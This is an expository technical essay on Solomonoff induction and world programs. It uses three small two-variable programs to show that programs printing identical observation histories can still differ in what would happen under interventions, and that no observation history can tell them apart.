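# Counterfactual structure in observationally equivalent world programs

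## World programs and the reasoner inside them

A world program is a computer program whose run is a candidate history of the world, including everything a reasoner in that world observes. The best-known theory of how to learn about such programs is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the early 1960s. It treats the observations so far as the output of an unknown program and predicts the next observation by weighing all the programs that could have produced them.

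Two world programs can produce the same observations forever and still differ in what their internal variables would have done if something had gone differently. A program's counterfactual structure is the full set of answers it implies to questions of the form "what would this variable have done had that one been different?" A reasoner inside the world may never have grounds to favor one counterfactual structure over another when the observations fit both. Its choice may depend entirely on how it writes programs down and on the probabilities it starts with.

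### Universal machines and the Solomonoff prior

A program needs a machine to run on. The usual choice is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes according to a fixed table of rules. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) describes the monotone machine, a type of Turing machine suited to prediction. It reads an input tape of 0s and 1s from left to right without going back. It also writes its output from left to right and never changes a symbol it has written. The machine may run forever, and its output can represent a reasoner's observation history, which also only grows.

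A universal machine can run any program. Here it is a monotone machine U that, when its tape begins with a description of a machine T, processes the rest of the tape exactly as T would. No description is the beginning of another, so U can always tell where the description ends.

The Solomonoff prior is the distribution over observation histories that results from feeding such a machine random bits. For a finite string x of 0s and 1s, M(x) is the probability that U, fed an infinite tape of fair coin flips, prints an output beginning with x. As a sum over programs,

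M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where |p| is the length of p in bits and the sum runs over every p that U has read, exactly and no further, at the moment it prints the last symbol of x. The weights come from the coin. A particular 30-bit program appears at the start of the tape only if 30 flips fall the right way, which has probability 2^(−30), and each extra bit halves the chance. Short programs therefore carry most of the weight, although nobody has put in a preference for simplicity by hand.

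Some of these programs read their own code from the tape and then print without reading any more of it. Others keep reading and use the later flips as randomness. For example, a program that copies the rest of the tape to the output behaves like a fair coin. The prior therefore covers both deterministic worlds and worlds with randomness.

After a history x, the reasoner assigns probability M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)) to the next symbol being b. The denominator is M(x0) + M(x1) rather than M(x) because on some tapes U prints x and then never prints again. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the procedure as elimination: the reasoner starts with all machines, weighted by simplicity, and removes each one that fails to print the symbol that just arrived. Suppose only two programs remain after the history 0101. One has 10 bits and keeps alternating, and the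 other has 13 bits and prints only 1s from then on. Their weights are 8 to 1, so the reasoner expects a 0 with probability 8/9. If the 0 arrives, the reasoner removes the longer program.

No computer can carry this out exactly. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the reason to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any computable prediction method, a computer can generate a sequence that the method never learns to predict. It does this by running the method and choosing, at each position, a symbol to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. A predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable. Solomonoff's predictor succeeds on all of them, so computers can only approximate it, and there is no general way to tell how close an approximation is.

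### The translation constant

Everything above depends on U. A program that is short on one universal machine may be long on another, just as a task may take one line in one programming language and a page in a second. The invariance theorem limits how much this can matter. Write K_U(x) for the length of the shortest program that makes U print x. Then for any two universal machines U and V there is a number c such that, for every string x,

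|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

This c is the translation constant. It depends on the two machines and not on x.

Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each found the theorem independently in the 1960s. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) gives a short proof. All the machines are numbered, and U is built to count the 0s at the start of its tape until it meets a 1. If it counts e zeros, it runs machine number e on the rest of the tape. Any program p for machine e therefore becomes a program for U when e zeros and a 1 are put in front of it. This adds e + 1 bits whatever p is, so the shortest program for x on U is at most e + 1 bits longer than the shortest program for x on machine e. The prefix works as an interpreter, like a program written in one language that runs programs written in another. Any two universal machines can interpret each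 other, so such a bound holds in both directions. The same prefix works for programs that print forever, which is the case that matters for world programs.

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Kolmogorov's expectation that the constant for "reasonable" machines would be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That is small compared with the length of a novel, but it allows large differences in probability. If translating between two machines takes 100 bits, the theorem allows their priors on a given string to differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

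Sterkenburg points out that the order of the choices also matters. If the two machines are fixed first, the gap stays below c for strings of any length, but someone who picks the machines after the string is fixed can make the gap as large as they like. Because there are infinitely many universal machines, there are infinitely many Solomonoff priors, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) stresses. Which of them a reasoner should use is in dispute.

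### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The main result in favor of Solomonoff induction concerns prediction. Let the true observation history be an infinite sequence that some program generates, and let e(n) be the predictor's error at position n, meaning 1 minus the probability that it gave to the symbol that in fact came next. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the bound as follows. If the sequence has a self-delimiting description of at most k bits (one whose end the machine can recognize without a marker), then

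e(1) + e(2) + e(3) + … ≤ k ln 2 + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on the sequence.

The program with the k-bit description prints every initial stretch of the true history, so it contributes about 2^(−k) to M for each one. M therefore never falls below roughly 2^(−k) on the true history, however long that history becomes. The product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each true symbol is at least M. Taking logarithms shows that the sum of −ln p(n) is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, where p(n) is the probability given to the nth true symbol. Since 1 − p(n) is never more than −ln p(n), the sum of the errors 1 − p(n) has the same bound.

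For a sequence with a 100-bit description, the errors over all time add up to at most about 69, ignoring the constant. The predictor therefore gives the true symbol a probability of one half or less on fewer than 140 occasions in an infinite history. If the world is random and a k-bit program computes its true probabilities, the expected sum of the squared differences between those probabilities and the predictor's is at most (k ln 2)/2 plus a constant.

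The errors can come arbitrarily late. A program that alternates 0 and 1 for 10^100 steps and then prints only 1s has a short description, because 10^100 is easy to specify. The predictor will do very well for a long time, then fail badly for a short while at the switch.

The theorem also assumes that the world is computable, or at least that its probabilities are. Sterkenburg counts this as a real assumption about nature. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) prefer to read the theorem as saying that the predictor's losses exceed those of any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount, whether or not the world is computable. The difference hardly matters for world programs, because they are computable by definition. On either reading, the reasoner gets good predictions of the next symbol.

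### Watching from outside and reasoning from inside

In Solomonoff's original problem, the predictor is outside the environment it predicts. Soares compares this to a wall with a slit through which the environment passes only one symbol each turn. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that adds action and reward to Solomonoff induction, sends its actions out through a second slit. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and liken it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is computing the player.

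An embedded reasoner is one whose own computation is part of the world it reasons about. In Soares's formulation, such a reasoner must use its observations to infer "a universe which embeds (and computes) the agent". The world program must produce the reasoner's observations and also compute the reasoner somewhere among its internal variables.

This changes the problem in several ways, and the most obvious is size. An exact Solomonoff inductor is uncomputable, so no computable world contains one. Limiting the inductor's resources does not help much, as Soares shows with a simple case. Take an inductor that considers only machines with descriptions shorter than some length l, running for at most t steps between observations. Simulating them all takes more than t steps, so any world that computes the inductor must also run for more than t steps between observations. The inductor therefore gives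 probability zero to every world in which it exists. Similarly, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if AIXI's environment contains another copy of AIXI, the true environment lies outside the class that AIXI considers.

One proposed repair, which Wyeth and Hutter view favorably, is to give the machines a reflective oracle. This device answers questions about machines that also have the oracle, and answers at random where a definite answer would lead to paradox. An AIXI built on these machines can be a member of its own hypothesis class, though it still has unlimited computing power. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further by treating the agent as only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. According to Soares, a more basic difficulty is that nobody has a settled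 account of what it means for a machine to embed a given algorithm.

The exact inductor is still useful as a limiting case. If a predictor with unlimited computing power cannot learn something from its observations, a faster computer will not help an embedded reasoner learn it from the same observations.

For questions about what would have happened otherwise, the most important difference between worlds is whether they take input from a reasoner outside them. Demski and Garrabrant describe two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside. The game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pictures, so he can find out what a different press would have done by giving the function a different input. Emmy lives inside her environment, which takes no input from her. Her choice is a fact about that environment, and she makes only one choice in the end,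 so it is unclear what it means to compare it with the others. A world program that contains its reasoner is like Emmy's environment in that it takes no outside input and runs in only one way.

### Three programs that print the same thing

Three very small world programs show the problem. Each has two variables, x and y, whose values are always 0 or 1, and prints y over and over. The sign ":=" means "set to", so "x := 1 − x" flips x.

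```
A:  x := 0
    repeat ( y := x;  print y;  x := 1 − x )

B:  x := 0;  y := 0
    repeat ( print y;  x := 1 − x;  y := 1 − y )

C:  y := 0
    repeat ( x := y;  print y;  y := 1 − y )
```

In A, x flips on every pass and y copies x. In B, both variables flip, and neither rule mentions the other variable. In C, y flips and x copies y. None of the programs is large enough to contain a reasoner, so the printed symbol stands for what a reasoner would see, and x stands for some state of the world that the reasoner would not see.

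Counting each print as one step, the first four steps run as follows.

| Step | x and y in A | x and y in B | x and y in C | Printed by A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

After step 4 each program flips back to the values of step 1, so the pattern repeats without end.

Programs are observationally equivalent if they print the same observation history. They are history-equivalent if their internal variables also take the same values at every step of the actual run. A, B and C all print 0101… forever and meet both conditions. Observationally equivalent programs need not be history-equivalent. For example, a program that always holds x at 0 while y flips would also print 0101…, but its x would differ from A's at step 2.

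The choice of step matters a little for C. Between prints, A and B both change x before y, so their variables agree after every instruction. C changes y first, so its variables briefly differ from theirs. All three programs agree at every print, which is when the table records their values.

A complete record of these steps, including the hidden variable, would therefore be the same for all three programs. In that record, x is 0 at step 1, and each program prints 0. What would each program have printed if x had been 1?

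## What a program says would have happened otherwise

The answer depends on how x comes to be 1. In the actual run x is 0 at step 1, so we have to change the program or its run. The best-defined of several ways to do this is to hold x at 1 throughout and let the rest of the program run as written.

### Holding a variable fixed

Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, gave this idea an exact form in 2017. An intervention in this sense turns one program into another. Someone chooses some of the program's variables and a value for each, and then makes two changes to the code:

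1. New instructions at the start set the chosen variables to the chosen values.
2. A new check comes before every original instruction. If the instruction would write to a chosen variable, the altered program leaves the value alone and otherwise carries on as before.

The chosen variables can still affect the rest of the program, but nothing in the program can affect them.

Icard defines a variable X as a direct cause of a variable Y if there are two interventions that fix every variable except Y, differ only in the value they give X, and leave Y with different final values. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the program's causal graph. The arrows represent dependence of any kind, not only causation in the ordinary sense. In Icard's example, a program can support the sentence "if the vase had been turquoise, then it would have been blue" even though turquoise does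 not cause blue.

A variable has a final value only if the program halts. A, B and C never halt, so the definitions, taken literally, give useless answers. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) counts "if x were 1, y would be 1" as true when every halting run of the altered program ends with y at 1. A program that never halts has no such runs, so both this sentence and "if x were 1, y would be 0" are true. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) requires the altered program to halt, which makes both sentences false.

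*On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) extended the approach to programs that run forever. Its programs have infinitely many variables and may write each one only once, so a quantity that changes over time becomes a series of variables, one for each step. An endless run then has a definite result, which is the value it eventually writes to each variable. The three programs have the following mechanisms (the rules by which they set their variables), where x(t) and y(t) are the values at the t-th print:

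```
A:  x(1) = 0               y(t) = x(t)          x(t+1) = 1 − x(t)
B:  x(1) = 0,  y(1) = 0    x(t+1) = 1 − x(t)    y(t+1) = 1 − y(t)
C:  y(1) = 0               x(t) = y(t)          y(t+1) = 1 − y(t)
```

Holding x at 1 now means setting x(t) to 1 for every t.

Applying an intervention i to a program P gives a program i(P). The counterfactual structure of P is the function that maps each computable intervention i to the complete record of the variables in the run of i(P). This definition takes the list of variables as given, and a different list can lead to different answers about what would have happened.

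Ibeling and Icard call two programs equivalent if they have the same record under every computable intervention, and weakly equivalent if they have the same record when nobody intervenes. A, B and C are weakly equivalent, which for these programs amounts to being history-equivalent. Peters, Bauer and Pfister (2020), in *Causal models for dynamical systems*, make the same distinction between "observationally" and "interventionally" equivalent models. Models can be observationally equivalent without being interventionally equivalent, which they call a fundamental problem for learning causes from data. Their observational equivalence covers all the variables in a model, so it is closer to history-equivalence than to printing the same symbols.

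### Three structures behind one record

With x held at 1, program A starts its first pass by copying x to y, so y becomes 1 and A prints 1. The instruction that would flip x has no effect. Every later pass is the same, so A prints 1111…. In B and C, no rule for y uses x, so both keep flipping y and print 0101… as before.

With y held at 1, all three programs print 1111…, because they print y. The difference is in x.

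| Variable held at 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | y stays at 1 | y keeps flipping | y keeps flipping |
| y | x keeps flipping | x keeps flipping | x stays at 1 |

Holding the variables at 0 gives the same results as holding them at 1, with 0 in place of 1. Icard's definition of direct cause asks whether the final value of Y differs. For a program that runs endlessly, the definition can be adapted to ask whether Y differs at some step. By this test, x is a direct cause of y in A, neither is a direct cause of the other in B, and y is a direct cause of x in C. Stopping the programs after a fixed number of prints and using Icard's original definition gives the same three causal graphs.

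B and C are especially hard to tell apart because they print the same symbols as each other whatever anyone does to x or y. This is because y follows the same rule in both and never depends on x. Their structures differ only in what x would have been.

### How much a program's code reveals

Working out the graph of a two-variable program takes a minute, but Icard proves that no method can do this for all programs, because direct causation between program variables is only semi-decidable. If X is a direct cause of Y, a computer can eventually establish this by trying all pairs of interventions, giving each pair a little more running time in turn, until it finds a pair that gives Y different values. If X is not a direct cause of Y, the search may go on forever.

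Icard proves that no other method would do better by taking an arbitrary machine and building a program that runs it on the value of X1 and writes the result to X2. In this program, X1 is a direct cause of X2 exactly when the machine does not compute a constant function, and there is no general test for that. A reasoner could therefore know the entire code of its world program and still be unable to work out parts of the program's counterfactual structure.

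Icard's other result is that every computably enumerable graph is the causal graph of some program. A graph is computably enumerable if a computer can list its arrows one after another, perhaps without end. The proof uses a program that finds two variables with non-zero values and searches the list for an arrow between them. If the program finds the arrow, it copies one value to the other and halts. Otherwise it runs forever. Knowing that the world is a program therefore narrows down its causal graph very little, and the graph may even contain loops.

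The same definitions work for programs that read random bits, which the Solomonoff prior also includes. Ibeling fixes the whole sequence of bits, so that the program behaves deterministically, and then intervenes. The probability of a counterfactual is the probability of drawing a sequence on which it is true.

In Icard's example of a race, a tortoise starts at position 1 and moves one place per step. A hare starts at 0, and at each step it has a one in four chance of jumping between 1 and 7 places. In one run the hare jumps one place at step 1, rests at step 2, and jumps three places at step 3, which brings it level with the tortoise at 4. If the hare had not jumped at step 1, the same later draws would have left it at 3 after step 3, one place behind. The run contains no draw for step 4, so we can give only a probability that the hare would have caught up by then, which is 3/14. The procedure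 is to work out the random draws from what happened, intervene, and run the altered program on the same draws.

### Where programs differ from equations

Most research on causal models uses equations. A structural equation model gives each variable as a function of others, and the state of the system is the solution to all the equations together. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its equation, for instance with X = 1, and solves again. Peters and colleagues compare the equations to lines in a computer program and interventions to replacing some of the lines. Icard gives an example in which the comparison fails.

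Alf's neighbors, Bea and Cam, would each like to help if Alf were in trouble, but neither wants to help if the other is already doing so. Each checks once whether the other is there. If not, each prepares to help and then goes, without checking again. With every variable starting at 0, the program is:

```
if trouble = 1 and cam_helps = 0 then bea_plans := 1
if trouble = 1 and bea_helps = 0 then cam_plans := 1
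bea_helps := bea_plans
cam_helps := cam_plans
```

If "trouble" is held at 1, both neighbors help. If "bea_helps" is also held at 1, the condition in the second line fails, so "cam_plans" stays at 0 and Cam does not help.

No system of structural equations can give both answers. If the solution with trouble = 1 already has Bea and Cam helping, it remains a solution when bea_helps = 1 replaces the equation for Bea. This is an instance of composition, the principle that if setting X would bring about both Y and Z, then setting X and Y would bring about Z. Composition fails for the program because, in the first run, bea_helps is still 0 when the second line reads it and becomes 1 only afterwards. If bea_helps is held at 1 from the beginning, the second line reads 1 instead.

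Programs can also detect an intervention and react to it. In their 2018 paper, Ibeling and Icard describe a short routine that flips a variable, checks whether the value changed, and flips it back. If the value did not change, an intervention is holding the variable fixed, and the program can switch to entirely different behavior. Adding this routine to A would not change the symbols it prints or the values of x and y at each print. With x held at 1, however, the new program could print 0000… or any other sequence its author chose. Very few logical laws about what would have happened therefore hold for all programs.

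Giving each step its own variable removes both difficulties. Ibeling and Icard accept that this deals with the Alf example, but they think it is too strict to require of every model, since people often use programs whose inner timing they do not know. Their 2019 theorem applies to programs that meet four conditions: each variable is written once, influence runs only from earlier variables to later ones, every computable intervention has a complete result, and holding a variable at a value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. For each such program, there is a system of computable structural equations that gives the same result under every intervention, and vice versa. The step-by-step versions of A, B and C meet all four conditions, so their disagreement does not come from a feature peculiar to programs.

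### A single change and a different start

Peters and colleagues describe holding a variable constant as setting its starting value and replacing its rule of change with one under which it never changes. One can also change a variable's value without changing its rule.

In the actual run, x is 0 at step 3. Setting x to 1 only at step 3 makes A print 011010…, because x keeps flipping from its new value and y keeps copying it. B and C still print 010101…. If y is set to 1 only at step 3 instead, A prints one wrong symbol and then recovers, because y copies x again at step 4. B and C print 011010…, and x changes along with y in C but not in B. A single change therefore reveals the same three structures as a permanent hold.

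The two kinds of intervention still differ in what they can produce. Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026), in *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, point out that a system whose state alone is changed can only follow paths that its original rules already allowed. In their example, a treatment cuts a tumor's volume by 60% at time 10. The tumor then regrows along the same curve as before, ten time units late, and its difference in size from an untreated tumor shrinks as both approach the same maximum. A single change to x in A also shifts the pattern in time, but the effect never fades. No starting value of x makes A print 1111…, so A prints it only if someone overrides a rule.

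Researchers make the same distinction for Boolean networks, which are systems of 0/1 variables with a rule for each. A, B and C are all Boolean networks. *Sequential Control of Boolean Networks with Temporary and Permanent Perturbations* (2020) defines control of a variable as fixing its value and replacing its rule with that constant, much as Icard does for programs. *Parallel One-Step Control of Parametrised Boolean Networks* (2020) separates one-step changes from temporary and permanent ones, and warns that a permanent change can introduce completely new behavior.

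Changing the starting state is milder still, because the whole run then obeys the program's rules. Starting x at 1 makes A print 1010…, while B still prints 0101…. C has no separate starting value of x to change, because it computes the first value of x from y. Making x equal 1 at step 1 in C requires either breaking the rule x(1) = y(1) or starting y at 1.

### Supposing that a computation came out differently

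Other suppositions concern the result of a computation. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes an agent that asks what would happen if its decision function f returned c for the input x, when f actually returns b. This is a logical counterfactual. It supposes something impossible, because a deterministic function always returns the same output for the same input.

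Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show how a logical counterfactual differs from an intervention. Two identical deterministic agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If they choose differently, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An intervention on one agent's action leaves the other's unchanged. If the other agent cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so defecting is better for any p. A logical counterfactual changes the output of the shared algorithm everywhere it runs, so both agents' actions change together. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better.

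The three small programs can illustrate the same contrast if they all flip their variables by calling one routine, flip(v), which returns 1 − v. If flip(0) had been 0, every variable would have stayed at 0, and A, B and C would all have printed 0000…. In B, this would have altered both x and y, even though neither directly causes the other. Programs with different causal graphs can therefore produce the same output under a logical counterfactual.

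It is harder to say what else such a supposition should change. Suppose that B flips x by subtraction and flips y by looking up the answer in a table. Whether a different result for the subtraction would change y depends on whether the two methods count as the same computation. In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein knew of no fully satisfactory formal account of logical counterfactuals, and found it unclear how to represent the links between computations or how a change in one should affect the others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* stipulates such links by giving the agents an agreed probability distribution over the ways in which their policies and the environment may depend on each other, and evaluates every deviation against that distribution. Suppositions about what programs output are also central to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of how a reasoner can tell which computations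 its world runs.

### Adjusting the past to fit

An intervention overrides at least one of the program's rules. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) reports the criticism that this amounts to a "small miracle", a local violation of the laws of nature. Backtracking avoids the miracle by keeping every rule and changing the background conditions so that the supposition is true.

In ordinary language, the same counterfactual question can have either meaning. In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) consider a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. Asking whether the student would have passed if they had attended could mean supposing that someone forced them to attend, or that an observer simply saw them attending. The second reading leaves room for whatever might have led the student to attend, such as being more interested in the subject.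 Park and colleagues argue that counterfactuals of this second kind need an account of how much the actual and imagined worlds have in common, but no theory of interventions.

von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, developed a general formal account. Their models have background variables U, which come from outside, and other variables, which the equations compute from U. They add a distribution P_B(u* | u), which gives the probability of each alternative background u* when the actual background is u. It usually favors alternatives close to u.

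The paper's main example has three equations, X = U₁, Y = X + U₂ and Z = X + Y + U₃. The actual values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background values U₁, U₂ and U₃ must be 1, 1 and −1. The question is what Z would have been if Y had been 3. An intervention sets Y to 3, leaves X at 1, and gives Z = 3. Backtracking raises Y to 3 by changing the background values, and there are many ways to do so. Raising U₂ to 2 also gives Z = 3, raising U₁ to 2 gives X = 2 and Z = 4, and raising both by a half gives Z = 3.5. The choice among these depends on P_B.

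The paper's result on indistinguishable models follows from the formula for these probabilities. The probability that Z actually has the value z while Y has the value y* in the imagined world is

P_B(y*, z) = Σ P(u) P_B(u* | u),

where the sum runs over all pairs of u and u* for which the equations give Z = z from u and Y = y* from u*. The equations matter only through their solutions, that is, the values they produce from each background. If two models have the same solutions for every background, the sums are identical. The models therefore agree on every backtracking counterfactual, whatever P_B is. Von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrate this with three models of two variables. In one, U sets X and X sets Y. In another, U sets Y and Y sets X. In the last, U sets both. All three have the solution X = Y = U.

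These models are one-step versions of A, C and B. Suppose an input u sets the starting value, so A begins with x(1) = u and C with y(1) = u. In both programs, x and y equal u at odd steps and 1 − u at even steps, so A and C agree on all backtracking counterfactuals. For example, if x had been 1 at step 1, then u would have been 1, and both programs would have printed 1010….

The result applies to B only if a single input sets both of its starting values. If x and y have separate inputs, B also has runs in which x and y differ. The closest alternative run with x(1) = 1 then changes only the input for x, and B still prints 0101….

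The agreement between A and C also depends on how few inputs they have. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proves that if the function from background values to variables is invertible, backtracking includes interventions as a special case, because some choice of background values always reproduces the intervention's effect. With one input, A and C do not meet this condition. No value of u gives both x(1) = 1 and y(1) = 0, so backtracking has no answer to a question that supposes both. Adding a separate input for each variable at each step would meet the condition, but then A and C would have different solutions and would no longer agree.

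Someone could try to avoid choosing between A and C by asking only backtracking questions, but they would then have no answer to what happens when something outside the normal course of events fixes a variable. Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard the two kinds of counterfactual as suited to different tasks. They cite experiments in which people backtracked more when asked about the causes of an imagined event than when asked about its effects.

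### Which readings separate the programs

The table gives the printed symbols under four readings of "if x had been 1".

| How x comes to be 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held at 1 throughout | 1111… | 0101… | 0101… |
| Set to 1 at step 3 only | 011010… | 010101… | 010101… |
| Given a starting value of 1 | 1010… | 0101… | x has no starting value |
| Backtracking, with one input per program | 1010… | 1010… | 1010… |

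The first three readings change x and leave the mechanisms for the other variables in place, so the answer depends on whether y takes its value from x, which the shared record leaves open. Making the same changes to y also separates B from C, through the hidden values of x. Backtracking leads to a disagreement only when the programs have inputs that can vary separately. Logical counterfactuals lead to a different dispute, about which computations count as the same. The problem of history-equivalent programs with different counterfactual structures is therefore about interventions, whether they last one step or the whole run.

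## Why no observation history can separate equivalent programs

Suppose that A, B or C computes the world, and that a reasoner in it receives the symbols 0101… and nothing else. The reasoner can never learn from these symbols which of the three programs it is. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Observationally equivalent programs give every observation history the same probability.
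2. In Bayesian updating, observations change the odds between two hypotheses only through the probabilities that the hypotheses gave to those observations.
3. The odds between equivalent programs therefore stay at their starting value forever.

For an observation history h, the rule for updating is

P(A | h) / P(C | h) = [P(A) / P(C)] × [P(h | A) / P(h | C)].

The left side is the odds after h, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities the two programs give to h. A and C both give probability 1 to 0, 01, 010 and every longer stretch of the pattern, so the ratio is always 1.

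The probability of each program can still change a great deal. Suppose the reasoner starts with 3% on A, 2% on B and 1% on C, and spreads the other 94% over programs that eventually print something else. As observations rule those programs out, A rises toward 50%, B toward 33% and C toward 17%. The three remain in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1 because the evidence supports only what they have in common.

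### Whether the premises hold

For deterministic programs, the premise about equal probabilities follows from the definition of observational equivalence. Under a slightly wider definition, programs that use random draws are equivalent if they assign the same probability to every finite history. Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023) describe two such programs in *Would life be more interesting if I were in AI?*. In both, half of all patients receive a treatment, treated patients recover with probability 0.7, and untreated patients recover with probability 0.5. One program gives every patient a 0.5 chance of recovery and treated patients a further, independent 0.4 chance. The other uses one draw for untreated patients and a separate draw for treated ones.

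The two programs give different probabilities that a patient who recovered without treatment would also have recovered with it. In the program with the shared draw, any draw that leads to recovery without treatment also leads to recovery with it, so the probability is 1. In the program with separate draws, a different draw would have determined the outcome under treatment, and the probability is 0.7. Both programs give the same probability to every combination of treatment and recovery, so no number of patient records can favor one answer over the other.

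Rückschloß and Weitkämper also prove that the distribution and the causal graph together determine the program if the reasoner considers only a restricted class of programs. The main restriction is that the presence of a cause, never its absence, can bring about an effect. The reasoner adopts this restriction before seeing any data, and it rules out the program with separate draws, in which the absence of treatment is one of the conditions for recovery.

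The premise requires that the programs agree forever. If two programs agree for a million symbols and then differ, the first symbol where they differ can eliminate one of them. A computer can find such a difference by running both programs, but no general method can confirm that there will never be one, so the reasoner may not know that its candidates are equivalent. Whether or not it knows, the odds stay the same as long as the programs agree.

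Seeing more of the world would not help the reasoner either. A, B and C are history-equivalent, so a reasoner who could also read x at every step would still give all three the same likelihood. The premise assumes that the reasoner knows what each program prints, though. A reasoner with limited computing power may be unsure of this, and may then treat equivalent programs differently.

The premise about updating belongs to the mainstream Bayesian theory of rationality, which Sterkenburg describes as requiring coherent probabilities and updating on evidence but putting no constraint on the prior. Rejecting this theory does not avoid the problem. Any method of learning from observations takes a history and returns a verdict. The worlds of A and C produce the same history, so the method returns the same verdict in both and is wrong in at least one. Adding randomness does not help, because a method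 that answers "A" with probability r in the world of A does the same in the world of C, where it is right with probability at most 1 − r.

Some theorems give conditions under which a Bayesian reasoner finds the true hypothesis as well as making good predictions. The best known is Joseph Doob's. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) assumes, among other things, that different hypotheses give different distributions over the data. The posterior then concentrates on the true hypothesis, unless that hypothesis belongs to a set to which the prior gives probability zero. A, B and C violate this assumption because they all give the same distribution over the data.

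Statisticians face the same problem in mixture models, which treat data as coming from several groups. Exchanging the labels of two groups changes the model's parameters but not the distribution of the data. *Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2022) lists the groups in a fixed order, so that only one labeling remains, and then applies Doob's theorem. This loses no information, because the labels had no meaning. Treating A, B and C as a single hypothesis would also satisfy Doob's assumption, but the reasoner would then learn only that the world is one of the three.

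### What the convergence theorem leaves open

The convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction holds even if some hypotheses give the same distribution, because it bounds only the gap between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. Equivalent programs give the same probabilities, so this gap can close without the predictor favoring any of them.

Suppose the predictor always guesses the symbol it finds more probable. According to *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, if the true history is deterministic and has prior weight w, the predictor makes at most log₂(1/w) wrong guesses. At each wrong guess, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong symbol, and the predictor discards that weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below w, so it can be halved at most log₂(1/w) times.

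In the example above, A, B and C have a combined weight of 6%, which allows at most four wrong guesses. If C were the only program that printed 0101…, its weight of 1% would allow six. The limit is lower when several programs print the true history because the predictor adds their weights together. It never needs to divide the total among them again. The error count does not include mistakes about which program is running.

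*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines the complexity of a distribution as the length of the shortest code for any machine that computes it, and the bound in the convergence theorem uses this length. If C computes the world but A computes the same distribution with a shorter code, the bound uses the length of A's code.

Sharper versions of the theorem have the same limitation. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* bounds future errors by the information about the true distribution that is missing from the history so far. In one of its examples, the first symbol contains a complete description of the distribution, and the bound on later errors falls from about six million to a small constant. Equivalent programs share the same distribution, so even a complete description of it can't distinguish between them.

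### The same predictor without programs

Solomonoff's predictor does not even need programs as its hypotheses. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, rewrite it as a mixture of probability distributions. Let I(i) be the code that tells a universal machine U to imitate machine number i. Collecting all the programs that begin with the same code gives

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|I(i)|) λᵢ(x),

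where the sum runs over all machines and λᵢ(x) is the probability that machine i prints an output beginning with x when its input comes from coin flips. The code for each machine sets its weight.

Each λᵢ is a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except that the probabilities of x0 and x1 may add up to less than the probability of x, because a machine can stop printing. A semimeasure only assigns a number to each string, so it doesn't specify variables, mechanisms, or what would have happened if a variable had been 1.

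The machines for A, B and C all have the same semimeasure, which is 1 for every initial stretch of 0101… and 0 for every other string. We can therefore replace their three terms in the sum with one term whose weight is the total of their weights, without changing M for any x. The sum then represents A, B and C as a single hypothesis.

Wood and colleagues prove that, leaving aside the empty string, every Solomonoff prior is a mixture of all the semimeasures that a computer can approximate from below, and every such mixture with suitable positive weights is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. Earlier results had shown only that the two types of prior agree up to constant factors.

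Wood and colleagues turn a mixture into a machine by breaking each weight into powers of one half and assigning each piece a code of matching length. A weight of 3/8, for example, is 1/4 + 1/8, so it gets a 2-bit code and a 3-bit code. Each code then runs a machine with the semimeasure that the weight belongs to. Someone who knows only the weight of 0101… could have its codes run A, B, C or any combination of them without changing the prior over observation histories.

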